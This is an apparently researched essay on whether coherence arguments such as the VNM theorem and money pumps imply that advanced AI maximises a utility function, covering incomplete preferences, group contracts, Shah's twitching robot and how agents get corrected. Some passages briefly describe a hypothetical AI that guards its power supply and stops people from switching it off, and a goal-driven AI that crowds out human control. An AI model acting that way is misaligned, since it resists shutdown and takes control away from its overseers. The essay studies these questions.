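### Gains that a market may pass up

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated markets with Wentworth and later wrote up the conversation. They agreed that a system might be impossible to money-pump and still pass up guaranteed gains. An argument from unexploitability to a utility function must therefore also assume that the system takes those gains. Soares admitted that he had sometimes conflated the two properties.

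Suppose someone offers Petra and Milo two deals. In the first, Petra loses one pepper and Milo gains two mushrooms. In the second, Petra gains three peppers and Milo loses two mushrooms. Petra vetoes the first and Milo vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Petra would have two more peppers and Milo would have as many mushrooms as before. She could then have given him one pepper, leaving each with one more pepper than before.

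Wentworth thinks competition explains why so many systems can't be money-pumped, but sees no equally strong reason for them to take every certain gain. Soares replies that people who want peppers will find a way to get these. They will make side payments if they can, and if they can't, they may still agree on a joint policy. Suppose the market is about to receive one of two offers with equal probability: a million dollars for Petra at a cost of one dollar to Milo, or the reverse. Both traders do better on average if they promise beforehand to accept whichever offer comes.

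This is a good reason to expect clever, well-coordinated traders to take such gains. It doesn't apply to the organs of a body, which Wentworth also thinks of as trading resources, because organs can't negotiate. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he doesn't think this tells us much about highly intelligent ones.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

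Soares's argument persuaded Wentworth that his earlier conclusion was wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that committee members have a reason to sign contracts that fill the gaps in the committee's preferences. They use themselves as the example, with the following utilities.

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

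Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza, and someone will offer to swap it for an anchovy pizza, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap because he knows that David would veto the second. They keep the mushroom pizza, although both prefer pepperoni. If each promises not to use his veto, they get pepperoni. This contract also completes their preferences over the three pizzas, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

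A simple promise won't always be acceptable to both. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and a three-in-four chance that they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they stay with what they have, and expected utility is 1.25 for John and 2.5 for David. If both give up their vetoes, John's expected utility rises to 2.5 but David's falls to 2.25, so David won't agree to the promise.

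The solution is to randomise the contract. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability one third, decided by a random draw when they sign. The chance of ending up with anchovy is still 75%, but the other 25% is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both gain 0.25. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same trick works for any preferential gap, so groups will keep signing contracts until no gaps remain.

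The argument works only if someone enforces the contract. In the first example, David likes anchovy best, so once John has let them swap to it, David would gain by breaking the contract and using his veto. John and David also have to agree about the probabilities. If David were sure that they would start with anchovy, he would see no benefit in the contract.

They also have to settle on terms. Both would be better off if David gave up his veto with any probability between one sixth and two thirds, but John wants it high and David wants it low. Each has a reason to exaggerate how much he dislikes the other's favourite, and they could lose the whole gain in the haggling. Such a contract would be far harder to write for millions of traders. Wentworth and Lorell ask why, if markets leave these gains unclaimed, nobody is getting rich by arranging the deals. The cost of arranging them may be part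 of the answer.

The randomised contract also differs from the pepper deals because it produces gains only on average. John might end up with anchovy when he could have kept mushroom, so a committee that refuses the contract hasn't necessarily given up a certain gain.

Thornley objects that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which is to refuse any swap that ranks lower for some member. An agent with foresight can avoid dominated strategies without completing its preferences. A single agent with these preferences could plan to trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. John can't do this because the second choice isn't his alone. The case for contracts is therefore stronger for groups whose members can't count on each other than for single agents with incomplete preferences.

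Wentworth and Lorell also note that their members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This is odd for people but could make sense if a designer or evolution fixes a system's preferences in advance and the system then follows them mechanically.

### Betting on who is right

Members who disagree about the probabilities can sign a different kind of contract. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes two people whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but the first is 90% sure it will be red and the second is 90% sure it will be green.

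If they always split the cake, each gets 20. Both would prefer that the robot give the whole cake to the first person if it is red and to the second if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own estimate.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do this. With equal weights it always splits the cake, and if one person's weight is above two thirds, it gives that person the whole cake whatever the colour. This is surprising because a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports using such a weighted sum, but his theorem assumes that the members share the same beliefs.

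Critch and Russell prove that the weights must shift as evidence comes in. The robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot observes. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the first person the whole cake now scores 27, and splitting it scores 20.

The robot still has a utility function, but it has no fixed priorities between the two people. Critch and Russell show that it acts like a single agent that is unsure which person's view of the world is correct, and that cares only about the cake of whoever is right.

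### A couple who want to be fair

Garrabrant thinks a group can have good reasons to violate independence. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, he describes a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They plan to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Bob already benefits greatly from the likely move to California, so they think it fair for Alice to get her choice if the job falls through.

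Garrabrant's proposed rule ranks options by the geometric average of the members' expected utilities. When two members count equally, the top-ranked option is the one with the highest product of their expected utilities. Suppose their utilities are as follows.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 4.2 | 9.24 |
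| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Boston beats Atlanta, but mixing the same 80% chance of California into both reverses the order. Independence forbids this.

The same rule can rank a coin toss above both of its possible results. If one city gives Alice a utility of 3 and Bob 1, and another gives Alice 1 and Bob 3, the product is 3 in either city. A fair coin toss between the cities gives each person an expected utility of 2, so the product is 4. An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes.

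If the couple looked only at what could still happen, they would want to toss again as soon as they saw the result, and a trader could charge them for each new toss. Garrabrant avoids this by making them updateless. They still care about how well Bob would have done in California, so when the job falls through they won't pay even a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston.

One reply, which Gustafsson also gives about the mother with one treat and two children, is that a fair result is a different outcome from an unfair one. The couple could then have an ordinary utility function, but the description of each outcome would have to include the chance Bob once had of getting the job, not just whether he got it. With the numbers above, the couple choose Atlanta only if that chance was more than one in four. If it was 5%, they choose Boston, even though they haven't gone to California in either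 case. Outcomes can be described this way, but that puts probabilities inside them, and the theorem was meant to keep the two separate.

Another reply is that Bob should compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant agrees they should if they could transfer utility freely, but he chose a big decision because compensation would be difficult.

A third critic says the couple have only a decision procedure, which shouldn't count as a preference. Garrabrant asks why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. He thinks it may make sense for one person to treat their own conflicting desires the way the couple treat theirs, and if a person is a kind of committee, it is hard to see a sharp difference between the person and the couple.

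### Economies and coalitions

Anna Salamon applies Garrabrant's idea to whole economies in a footnote to *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. An economy has no fixed utility function, because people with different goals gain and lose money. Suppose some farmers learn that there might be a drought and spend heavily on water tanks. If the drought doesn't come, they have less to spend on everything else, so the economy builds fewer of the things they want than it would have if there had been no risk. The chance of a drought has changed the economy's effective preferences in the case where no drought comes, which violates independence.

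Salamon offers an economy only as a possible example of a powerful optimiser that isn't an expected utility maximiser. She knows of no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves, armies and people who would capture its central bank, but she also knows of none for how a utility maximiser keeps parts of its own mind from acquiring new goals.

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that we should think of all agents as coalitions of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete. He thinks maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities is a poor way to hold a coalition together. If two people each value cake in proportion to how much they get, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will either give all the cake to one of them or not care who gets it.

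One critic answered that people with such preferences should be willing to give the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, because before they know who that is, both can expect more cake on average. Ngo replied that each would have a reason to lie about the costs, and that the one who turned out to get nothing would have a reason to break the deal. Another critic argued that any merger that leaves no gains unclaimed must produce an expected utility maximiser. Ngo grants that a single trusted decision-maker would be more efficient, but thinks members would be unwise to hand over that much power. Democracies accept some inefficiency for the same reason.

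He therefore wants coalitions to agree on procedures that give each member a reason to be honest. When two people share a cake, for instance, one can cut it and the other choose. For more complicated agents, he suggests a prediction market to combine the members' forecasts, auctions to decide whose plan controls the agent's actions, and votes to settle its values. The market prices would act as the agent's beliefs and the vote results as its goals. Ngo describes this as vague and tentative, and we can't yet use it to predict how a particular coalition would behave.

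In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalize a small part of the idea. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility from each outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability. To get a coalition's distribution, they raise each member's probability for an outcome to a power that reflects the member's weight, multiply the results together, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the coalition's distribution than under its own.

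If there are only two possible outcomes, two members with different distributions can't both benefit from a coalition. The coalition's probability for the first outcome lies between theirs. Lowering the higher probability helps the member who holds it only if it was below one half, and raising the lower probability helps the other member only if it was above one half. These conditions can't both hold, because the higher probability would then be less than the lower one.

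With three outcomes, both members can benefit. Suppose one assigns the outcomes probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the other assigns 90%, 2% and 8%. An equally weighted coalition assigns about 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%. Each member's expected utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, because the coalition puts more weight on the outcome both favour. If the coalition instead took a plain average of the probabilities, it could never make one member better off without harming another.

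The model equates what an agent expects with what it wants. Lee and colleagues argue that this is justified for language models because training rewards them for giving high probability to the training text. Their theorems describe which coalitions would benefit all their members, but finding such members inside an actual network is a separate problem.

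## Why some utility function fits any behaviour

Every example so far has used a fixed list of outcomes, such as pizzas, cities or sums of money. An agent with inconsistent preferences had no utility function over that list. But the VNM theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. If we describe outcomes in enough detail, we can find a utility function for anything an agent might do, so we may learn very little about an agent from knowing that it has one.

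### A robot that only twitches

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a general way to build such a function. Suppose we know what an agent would do after every possible history, where a history is everything that has happened up to the moment of choice. We then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, which is the highest score possible, so it seems to maximise this function whatever it does.

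The function needs a small change for agents that can break. Suppose a robot's next movement will tip it off a table and smash it, but holding still for one second would let it carry on for years. Holding still scores 0 for that second and 1 for every later one, so its total is higher than that of the movement the robot will actually make. We can fix this by giving 1 to a whole history if the agent would have taken every action in it, and 0 to all other histories.

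Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches, perhaps because a random number generator drives its motors. By this construction it is a perfect expected utility maximiser, because its utility function gives the top score to whatever it does, even breaking down on a particular day. Nobody can exploit it, because it doesn't respond to offers. It could even contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its motors.

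In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez distinguishes this robot from one that wants to twitch for as long as possible. The second robot would have reasons to guard its power supply and stop people from switching it off, which is the kind of behaviour people worry about in advanced AI. Both robots maximise a utility function, so maximising one can't be what makes the second robot dangerous. Shah thinks people probably will build AI systems that pursue goals, but he argues that this is a prediction about what people build, which the theorem doesn't support.

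The axioms still rule out some preferences when outcomes are whole histories. For instance, if an agent had Allais preferences between lotteries over possible lives, no utility function over lives would represent them. But the agent lives only one of those lives, and its behaviour in that life can't show that its preferences among the others are incoherent.

### States and trajectories

A state is how the world is at one moment, and a trajectory is a whole history of states and actions. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo applies this distinction to a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

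If only the final state matters, the traveller has wasted $150. The same is true if each day in a given city has a fixed value to them. One of the three cities must be at least as good as the other two, so going there and staying is at least as good as circling for ever, and it saves the fares. But if outcomes are trajectories, the traveller may prefer lives in which they go round in a circle, and coherence rules out nothing they could do.

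We could therefore insist that agents have preferences only about states, but the theorem doesn't justify this restriction, since it works for any set of outcomes, and the restriction excludes some sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. No single state settles whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be missing or forged. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Someone who wants to keep their promises also cares about how their present actions relate to past ones.

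Ngo argues that "coherent behaviour" is not well defined even with the restriction to states. The VNM axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, including preferences between lotteries it will never be offered. Observed behaviour is a series of choices over time, and the agent never faces exactly the same choice twice. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, most people would call that inconsistent, but strictly speaking the second offer was of an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one. We ignore such differences because we think they don't matter, but no axiom prevents an agent from caring enormously about them.

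Even if we ignore these details, an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent. We also usually have to guess what an agent believes, and almost any series of choices makes sense given strange enough beliefs. For example, someone who always takes the slower road may be convinced that the faster one is about to flood.

An observer could address these problems by deciding which features of the world count, which beliefs are reasonable, and how much indifference to allow. Ngo objects that the resulting standard rests on human judgement and no longer follows from the mathematics. He would rather ask whether a system is "goal-directed", an admittedly vague notion that at least allows for the author and the musician. He later lost confidence in his formal definitions of coherence over states and over trajectories, but stood by the broad argument.

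His argument doesn't imply that every description of the outcomes is equally good. Economists routinely treat an ice cream now and an ice cream a second from now as the same good, which gives them predictions that can turn out wrong. But nobody has derived from the axioms that a very capable agent would be coherent under the descriptions that people find natural.

### Paying for the trip

The freedom to redescribe outcomes also weakens money-pump arguments. Bales considers an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may want a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If each swap is worth more than a penny to it, every trade leaves it better off.

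Grace (2021) points out that people are often in this position, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. She imagines an airline gloating that it has money-pumped a customer who flew out and back. The customer is home again with less money, but isn't worried because they had a reason to go. Grace suggests that the twitching robot might likewise have refined preferences about whole histories.

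This defence fails under Gustafsson's rule, which counts a difference between outcomes only if rationality permits caring about it. The rule may be reasonable for judging what rationality requires, but it doesn't help predict what a machine will do, because a machine may care about things it is irrational to care about.

We could instead look for evidence of what the agent values. Suppose someone offers Ngo's traveller the whole loop as a package for $150. A tourist who enjoys the trip will buy it. Someone who is merely drawn from each city to the next may refuse it, even though they would have paid for each leg separately. Their behaviour still fits some utility function over trajectories, but that function must score buying three separate tickets high and buying the same journey as a package low, which makes it much odder than the tourist's. Several people have tried to make the theory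 rule out some behaviour by excluding functions like this one.

### Simple utility functions

Demski accepts that utility theory rules out no behaviour on its own. He proposes adding the claim that highly capable agents tend to behave in ways that a simple utility function explains.

Assuming that an agent's utility function is simple can rule out nearly all behaviour. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of 1,000 steps, so there are 2^1000 possible sequences. By Shah's construction, every sequence maximises some utility function. But if the function must have a description of at most 100 binary digits, there are fewer than 2^101 possible descriptions. If we also know how the buttons affect the world and how the agent breaks ties, each description determines one sequence, so fewer than 2^101 sequences remain possible.

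But we would exclude just as many by assuming that the agent follows a simple rule for pressing buttons. The rule "press left every time" is about as simple as a rule can be, and it doesn't refer to anything the agent wants. The assumption of simplicity excludes them in both cases, and Demski claims that simple goals will predict better than simple rules. He thinks this is often true of people who face an unusual situation and have time to think. For example, if a driver on the way to the airport finds the usual road closed, their habit of turning left at the church no longer helps us predict their route, but their goal of catching a plane still does.

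Ngo replies that we already knew this from everyday talk of beliefs and goals, and that utility theory sometimes does worse than such talk. Many people follow rules such as "never lie", which are short to state but correspond to complicated utility functions. Demski agrees that simple rules describe some agents better, and claims only that simple utility functions are useful often enough to keep in mind. He is also unsure what would support the claim about highly capable agents. The usual coherence arguments don't support it, although he thinks someone might be able to build simplicity into them.

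Fernandez uses the same idea to define a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected utility maximiser. A chess program probably passes, because the easiest way to predict its next move is to ask what you would do if you were trying to win. The twitching robot fails, because a program can predict it by printing "twitch" again and again. Another program could model the whole universe and work out which movement best satisfies a utility function that favours twitching in just this way, but it would be much longer and predict no better. The choice of programming language affects this comparison only by a limited amount.

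He also offers a version that depends on the observer, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if that is your best way of predicting it. Shah objected that some of his relatives can best predict a laptop by treating it as pursuing goals, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. His objection doesn't affect the version about the shortest program, but there is no general method for finding that program. Another commenter noted that you would have to work out how a system behaves to check whether it acts like a maximiser. You could then look directly for the behaviour you feared, such as deceiving people, without asking about utility functions.

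### Caring about the distant future

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes restores content to the idea of a VNM agent in a different way, by specifying what its preferences are about. In a reply to *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, he suggests thinking of a perfect VNM agent as one that cares only about how the distant future turns out. An agent that acts only somewhat like a VNM agent then cares about the future among other things.

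Arguments from exploitation apply fully to an agent that cares only about how the world ends up, because paying for a series of trades that returns it to where it started is a waste. An agent that also cares about how it acts can admit that its behaviour is exploitable and still want to behave that way. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease but refuses to lie to get funding may end up with less money than they could have had, but they haven't made a mistake by their own standards.

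Byrnes thinks that any intelligent mind must care about the future to some extent, since one that didn't would look mechanical, "writhing around or whatever". But he doubts that as an agent becomes smarter and more reflective, even a weak concern for the distant future will crowd out all its other concerns. If an agent that values honesty considers making itself dishonest, it will judge the plan by its present values and find it bad. Its honesty therefore seems protected in the same way as its goals for the future.

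He does accept that, other things equal, agents who care only about the distant future will outcompete the rest, in that they will have more influence on it. An AI that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to remain in control. Salamon isn't sure that this counts as outcompeting in the ordinary sense. An agent that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because supervising them all would take too many resources. Minds that don't share its goal would then achieve it. Whether the environment favours agents that care only about the future is a separate question from what coherence implies.

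### A planner's stored values

Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* shows where coherence has consequences for an agent that cares only about the end result. He describes a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it, using one of four operations each turn. Only the final number earns points.

A player who tried every sequence of operations would have to check 4^10, or about a million. The player can finish much faster by working backward from the end and storing the best score obtainable from each number at each turn, which takes about a thousand entries. Wentworth calls this store a value cache.

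In a smaller version of the game, the player starts with 3 and has two turns. On each turn, the player can either add 1 to the number or double it. After the first turn, the number is 4 or 6.

| Number after one turn | If the player adds 1 | If the player doubles | Value to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5, worth 2 points | 8, worth 9 points | 9 |
| 6 | 7, worth 4 points | 12, worth 6 points | 6 |

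A player with these stored values adds 1, because 9 is more than 6, then doubles and scores 9. Now suppose an error changes the stored value of 6 to 10. The player doubles instead and reaches 6, where the best remaining move leads to 12. The player scores 6 points, although 9 were available.

Someone could spot the error without playing the game. The value of a number must equal the highest value among the numbers it can become on the next turn, a simple case of what programmers call a Bellman equation. The value of 6 should therefore be the larger of 4 and 6, not 10. This check uses only three entries and requires no knowledge of the player's goals, because the rule is the same however many points each final number earns. If the stored values break the rule, no assignment of points to final numbers makes them all correct. Wentworth thinks something similar happens to people, who learn to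 value many things as means to an end and can pick up wrong values from others. A catchy idea might lead someone to believe that spreading it is important, whatever else they want.

Wentworth's conclusion that a system with inconsistent stored values doesn't maximise any utility function over final outcomes is too strong if it is meant as a claim about behaviour. If the error had raised the value of 6 only to 8, the player would still have chosen 4 and scored 9. Even the player who ends up with 12 acts like a flawless player for whom 12 earns the most points. Someone who can read the stored values can see that the planner is faulty, but may not be able to tell from its moves in a single game.

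Wentworth therefore also considers agents that have no stored values, or whose stored values we can't see. For these he uses the agent's policy, which is what it would do from each possible starting point. Suppose an agent would swap a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie, when it could have kept whichever it started with. If it would make each swap on the same turn and always randomises between equally good options, then having a carrot on the next turn must be worth more than having a cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza, so no set of values fits. If the agent may break ties however it likes, all three must have the same value. With enough cycles of this kind, everything must have the same value, and the agent has no goal.

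The agent can start with only one of the three foods, so no single run would reveal all of these choices. This is a serious obstacle with a person but a smaller one with a computer program, because we can restore a saved copy and start it with a different food. This partly answers Ngo's complaint that the axioms concern hypothetical choices. We still have to assume that the agent cares only about what it has at the end.

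The constraint disappears if the agent also cares about its moves along the way. Suppose the player with the faulty entry gets 4 extra points for doubling a 6. Then 6 really is worth 10, and doubling at the start is the best move. A reply below the essay shows that, for any set of stored values, we can work backward from the last turn and choose rewards for individual moves that make every value correct. Wentworth therefore thinks that coherence is interesting only for long-range planning, and that a rock can count as maximising utility in the short term.

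One reader objected that there is plenty of room between a long-range planner and a rock. Bob wants to get out of debt eventually, but he also wants always to act with honour. We can still test whether his choices are coherent if we know that debt and honour are the only things he cares about. Among equally honourable plans, he should choose the one that leaves him with the least debt, and we could tell if he didn't. We lose this test only when we allow that he might care about anything at all.

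### Having a utility function without using one

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks people read far too much into the VNM theorem. In his comments on *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, he says the test for VNM rationality is roughly "can you be dutch booked?" and complains that people imagine it as a particular design for a mind. An agent that can't be dutch booked behaves in accordance with some utility function, but that function may be enormously complicated, unknown to anyone, and useless for making decisions. Habryka says he doesn't know what he values, but he still won't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back, unless he turns out to value the rides themselves.

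Salamon thinks the theorem applies to real minds only if they meet further conditions. For example, a mind must keep control of its hardware without spending resources on it, and it must care about the outside world but not about how it makes decisions. It must also be unable to gain by becoming a different kind of mind. People do gain this way when they adopt ethical principles that make others want to be their friends. Habryka answers that none of these conditions is among the axioms. He says he can care about how his mind runs, and respond to incentives to run it differently, without anyone being able to exploit him.

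He is right that the theorem requires no particular design. But his test treats avoiding exploitation as nearly the same thing as having a utility function. Thornley's agent with preferential gaps and McClennen's resolute chooser can both avoid exploitation without needing a utility function over the outcomes on offer.

Another commenter objected that nobody can apply the test without first deciding what counts as a loss. The taxi ride is a waste for Habryka because he would be back in New York with less money and doesn't enjoy taxis. Because we know this, we can predict that he will refuse. If we knew only that he couldn't be exploited as judged by his own standards, but not what those standards were, we couldn't predict whether he would take the ride.

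### What a forecaster learns

Knowing an agent's utility function can be very useful for predicting its choices. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs to choose between and infinitely many lotteries. If the agent is coherent, we can predict all these choices from ten numbers, one for each outcome. Two of the numbers only fix the scale, and we can estimate the other eight from a few choices and then predict the rest.

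The coherence argument puts a forecaster in a much worse position, because it implies that advanced AI will maximise some utility function but gives no clue which one. Bales therefore rejects the premise of informativeness, adding that the probabilities are as free to vary as the utilities. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour.

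Shah also makes the point by imagining a world without chance, in which an AI can foresee exactly what each action will lead to. The axioms about risk place no constraints on the AI there, so it only has to rank outcomes consistently. If advanced AI would be dangerous in our world, it would presumably be dangerous in that one too, yet it is hard to believe that a consistent ranking is enough to make an AI dangerous.

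A forecaster who knows even a little about the utility function can predict behaviour better. Suppose a robot can go left, to a single final state, or right, to a junction that leads to three others. If we draw the utility of each final state at random from the same distribution, the best of the four has a three-in-four chance of being on the right. So we should expect the robot to go right, even without knowing its utilities. The AI researcher Alex Turner has proved more general results, in which most reward functions lead a patient agent towards positions from which it can reach more final states.

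But suppose we attach the random utilities to whole sequences of button presses, and the robot can press the same buttons at every step, whether or not they do anything. Each first press then begins the same number of sequences, so each is equally likely to begin the best one, and the forecaster can't predict which way the robot will go. The prediction in the first case came from assuming that the robot's utilities attach to final states.

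Whether a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster, as people often fear, also depends on the kind of function. If a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the others, a small error might be giving 1 to a single history in which somebody stubs a toe. An error about a broad goal, such as whether people's experiences should reflect reality, could be far more serious.

Bales suggests two sources of the missing information. If future systems descend from today's, studying current training methods may show what sorts of goals those methods produce. More abstractly, capable agents may tend to have simple utility functions, perhaps because these are easier to compute with. He also wonders whether, once we had this information, we would learn much more from knowing that the agent maximises expected utility. For example, anyone who knows that a chess program is trying to win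 can already predict a good deal about its next move.

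## Whether the environment corrects an agent towards one utility function

An observer can write down a utility function for anything an agent does, but the agent may still have conflicting goals. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but only the second couple are likely to drive off, once they agree where to go.

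Her other example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 a week, which adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. Some utility function ranks this series of purchases above all others. But if the program in fact wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

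Grace therefore thinks coherence arguments can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as they make some behaviour more likely. Whether they do depends on correction, meaning any process by which an agent's losses from inconsistent choices change its later behaviour.

### How losses could change an agent

Grace describes three routes to coherence. An agent may notice its losses and correct itself, its makers or training may correct it, or more coherent rivals may displace it. None of these requires anyone to know the utility theorem.

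AI Impacts lists several conditions an agent must meet to reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be a relation among a great many preferences that it can't easily inspect. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention. The prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become more consistent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. If any condition fails, the agent doesn't change, even though it has an incentive to. AI Impacts concludes that agents face some pressure towards coherence, though it may be too weak to matter in many cases.

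The agent also needs at least one stable preference by which a loss makes it worse off. In AI Impacts' example, an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and it also prefers any fruit to nothing. If the agent pays to trade round this circle, the last preference makes it worse off, because the money could have bought more fruit. Without that preference, the agent would be poorer but might not be worse off.

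When an AI's makers correct it, they decide what counts as a loss. Suppose you would never pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI values red balls more on Tuesdays and buys you one for $15. Grace points out that the AI is not incoherent, since it may value Tuesday's balls differently, but you would still want to change it. Makers mostly push an AI towards their own preferences, so it becomes coherent only to the extent that those preferences are coherent.

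Developers could also train models for consistency directly. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes giving language models artificial choice problems and penalising inconsistent answers. If a model states probabilities for several events, for example, the penalty is the largest profit that a Dutch book could guarantee per unit staked. Andrews stresses that this doesn't determine the model's goals, and that a model could pass with a terrible utility function. The tests apply within one role at a time, such as a weather forecaster or a grocery shopper, because it is unclear whether a model's answers should agree across roles. So a model could pass them all and have a different utility function in each role.

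Rivals can push an agent towards coherence even if nobody designed or supervises it. David Udell's *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some replicators go round in circles, and others reach a situation by a wasteful route. Those that never double back more reliably reach situations that help them reproduce, so selection favours them. At first the traps are accidental, because lifeless surroundings don't seek out weaknesses. Once there are coherent agents, they can look for incoherent ones and take their resources, which raises the pressure. Udell notes that most machine-learning models train alone and so face gentler pressure, though enough training might make up for that.

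But coherence can also be a disadvantage in a race. A reader of Udell's essay compares an agent that never makes a mistake with one that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but takes 1% less time per step. If a single mistake loses the race, the faster agent wins more often than not at any distance up to 68 steps, because 0.99^68 is just over one half. This advantage may disappear if the careful agent survives long enough to exploit the other's mistakes.

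Competition between exploiters may also protect their victims. A lone trader can charge an agent a whole unit for every swap, but a rival can offer the same swap for less. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) consider consumers who may change their minds over time and wrongly predict their own behaviour. They prove that in a competitive market at equilibrium, no such consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves her with less than she started with, although a monopolist could have exploited her. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson 2004) adds that such losses become plausible when trading itself is costly and people are mistaken about what they will do later. The result doesn't cover every kind of incoherence, but it weakens the assumption that more exploiters always means more pressure to reform, since an incoherent agent may lose more to one clever trader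 than to many competing ones.

### Three repairs for one cycle

An illustrative example shows how much the details of correction matter. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It has no foresight and will pay one unit of money for any swap it likes. When it notices that it has an item it held before but less money, it reverses one of the three preferences.

Reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle. If the agent comes to prefer B to A, its ranking is B, C, A. If it comes to prefer C to B, its ranking is C, A, B. If it comes to prefer A to C, its ranking is A, B, C. The table shows how the final ranking depends on what the agent had when it met the trader, and on whether it blames its last swap or its first.

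| Starts with | Buys in turn | New ranking if it blames the last swap | New ranking if it blames the first swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, B, A | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| B | A, C, B | C, A, B | B, C, A |
| C | B, A, C | A, B, C | C, A, B |

The agent loses three units in every case, and always ends up with a consistent ranking. But an agent that blames its last swap will rank the item it started with at the bottom, and an agent that blames its first swap will rank the same item at the top. Two copies of one agent could therefore meet the same trader, lose the same amount, and come away wanting opposite things. (The agent still needs consistent preferences about lotteries before it has a utility function in the full sense.)

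The agent could choose between the repairs less arbitrarily if its preferences differed in strength. It might keep the two it would give up the most to satisfy and reverse the weakest. Grace expects that reformed agents will usually resemble what they were before, with less internal conflict. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as a passion for riding dolphins. This seems right, and it makes reform much more predictable than the table suggests. Still, rates of eleven and fourteen fit the agent's earlier choices equally well. Grace says in a note that there may be no well-defined right way for an agent to correct its own preferences.

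Repairs can also undo each other. Suppose there is a fourth item, D, which the agent likes less than A but more than B, and the agent blames its last swap. It starts with A, goes round the original cycle, and comes to prefer B to A. But it still prefers A to D and D to B, so it has a new cycle. If it starts with B next time, the trader can sell it D, then A, then B again. The agent blames the last swap and goes back to preferring A to B, which restores its original preferences. The trader can repeat this for as long as the agent has money. An agent that checked all its other preferences before making a repair would avoid this trap, but checking takes longer as the number of options grows.

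### When repairs cost something

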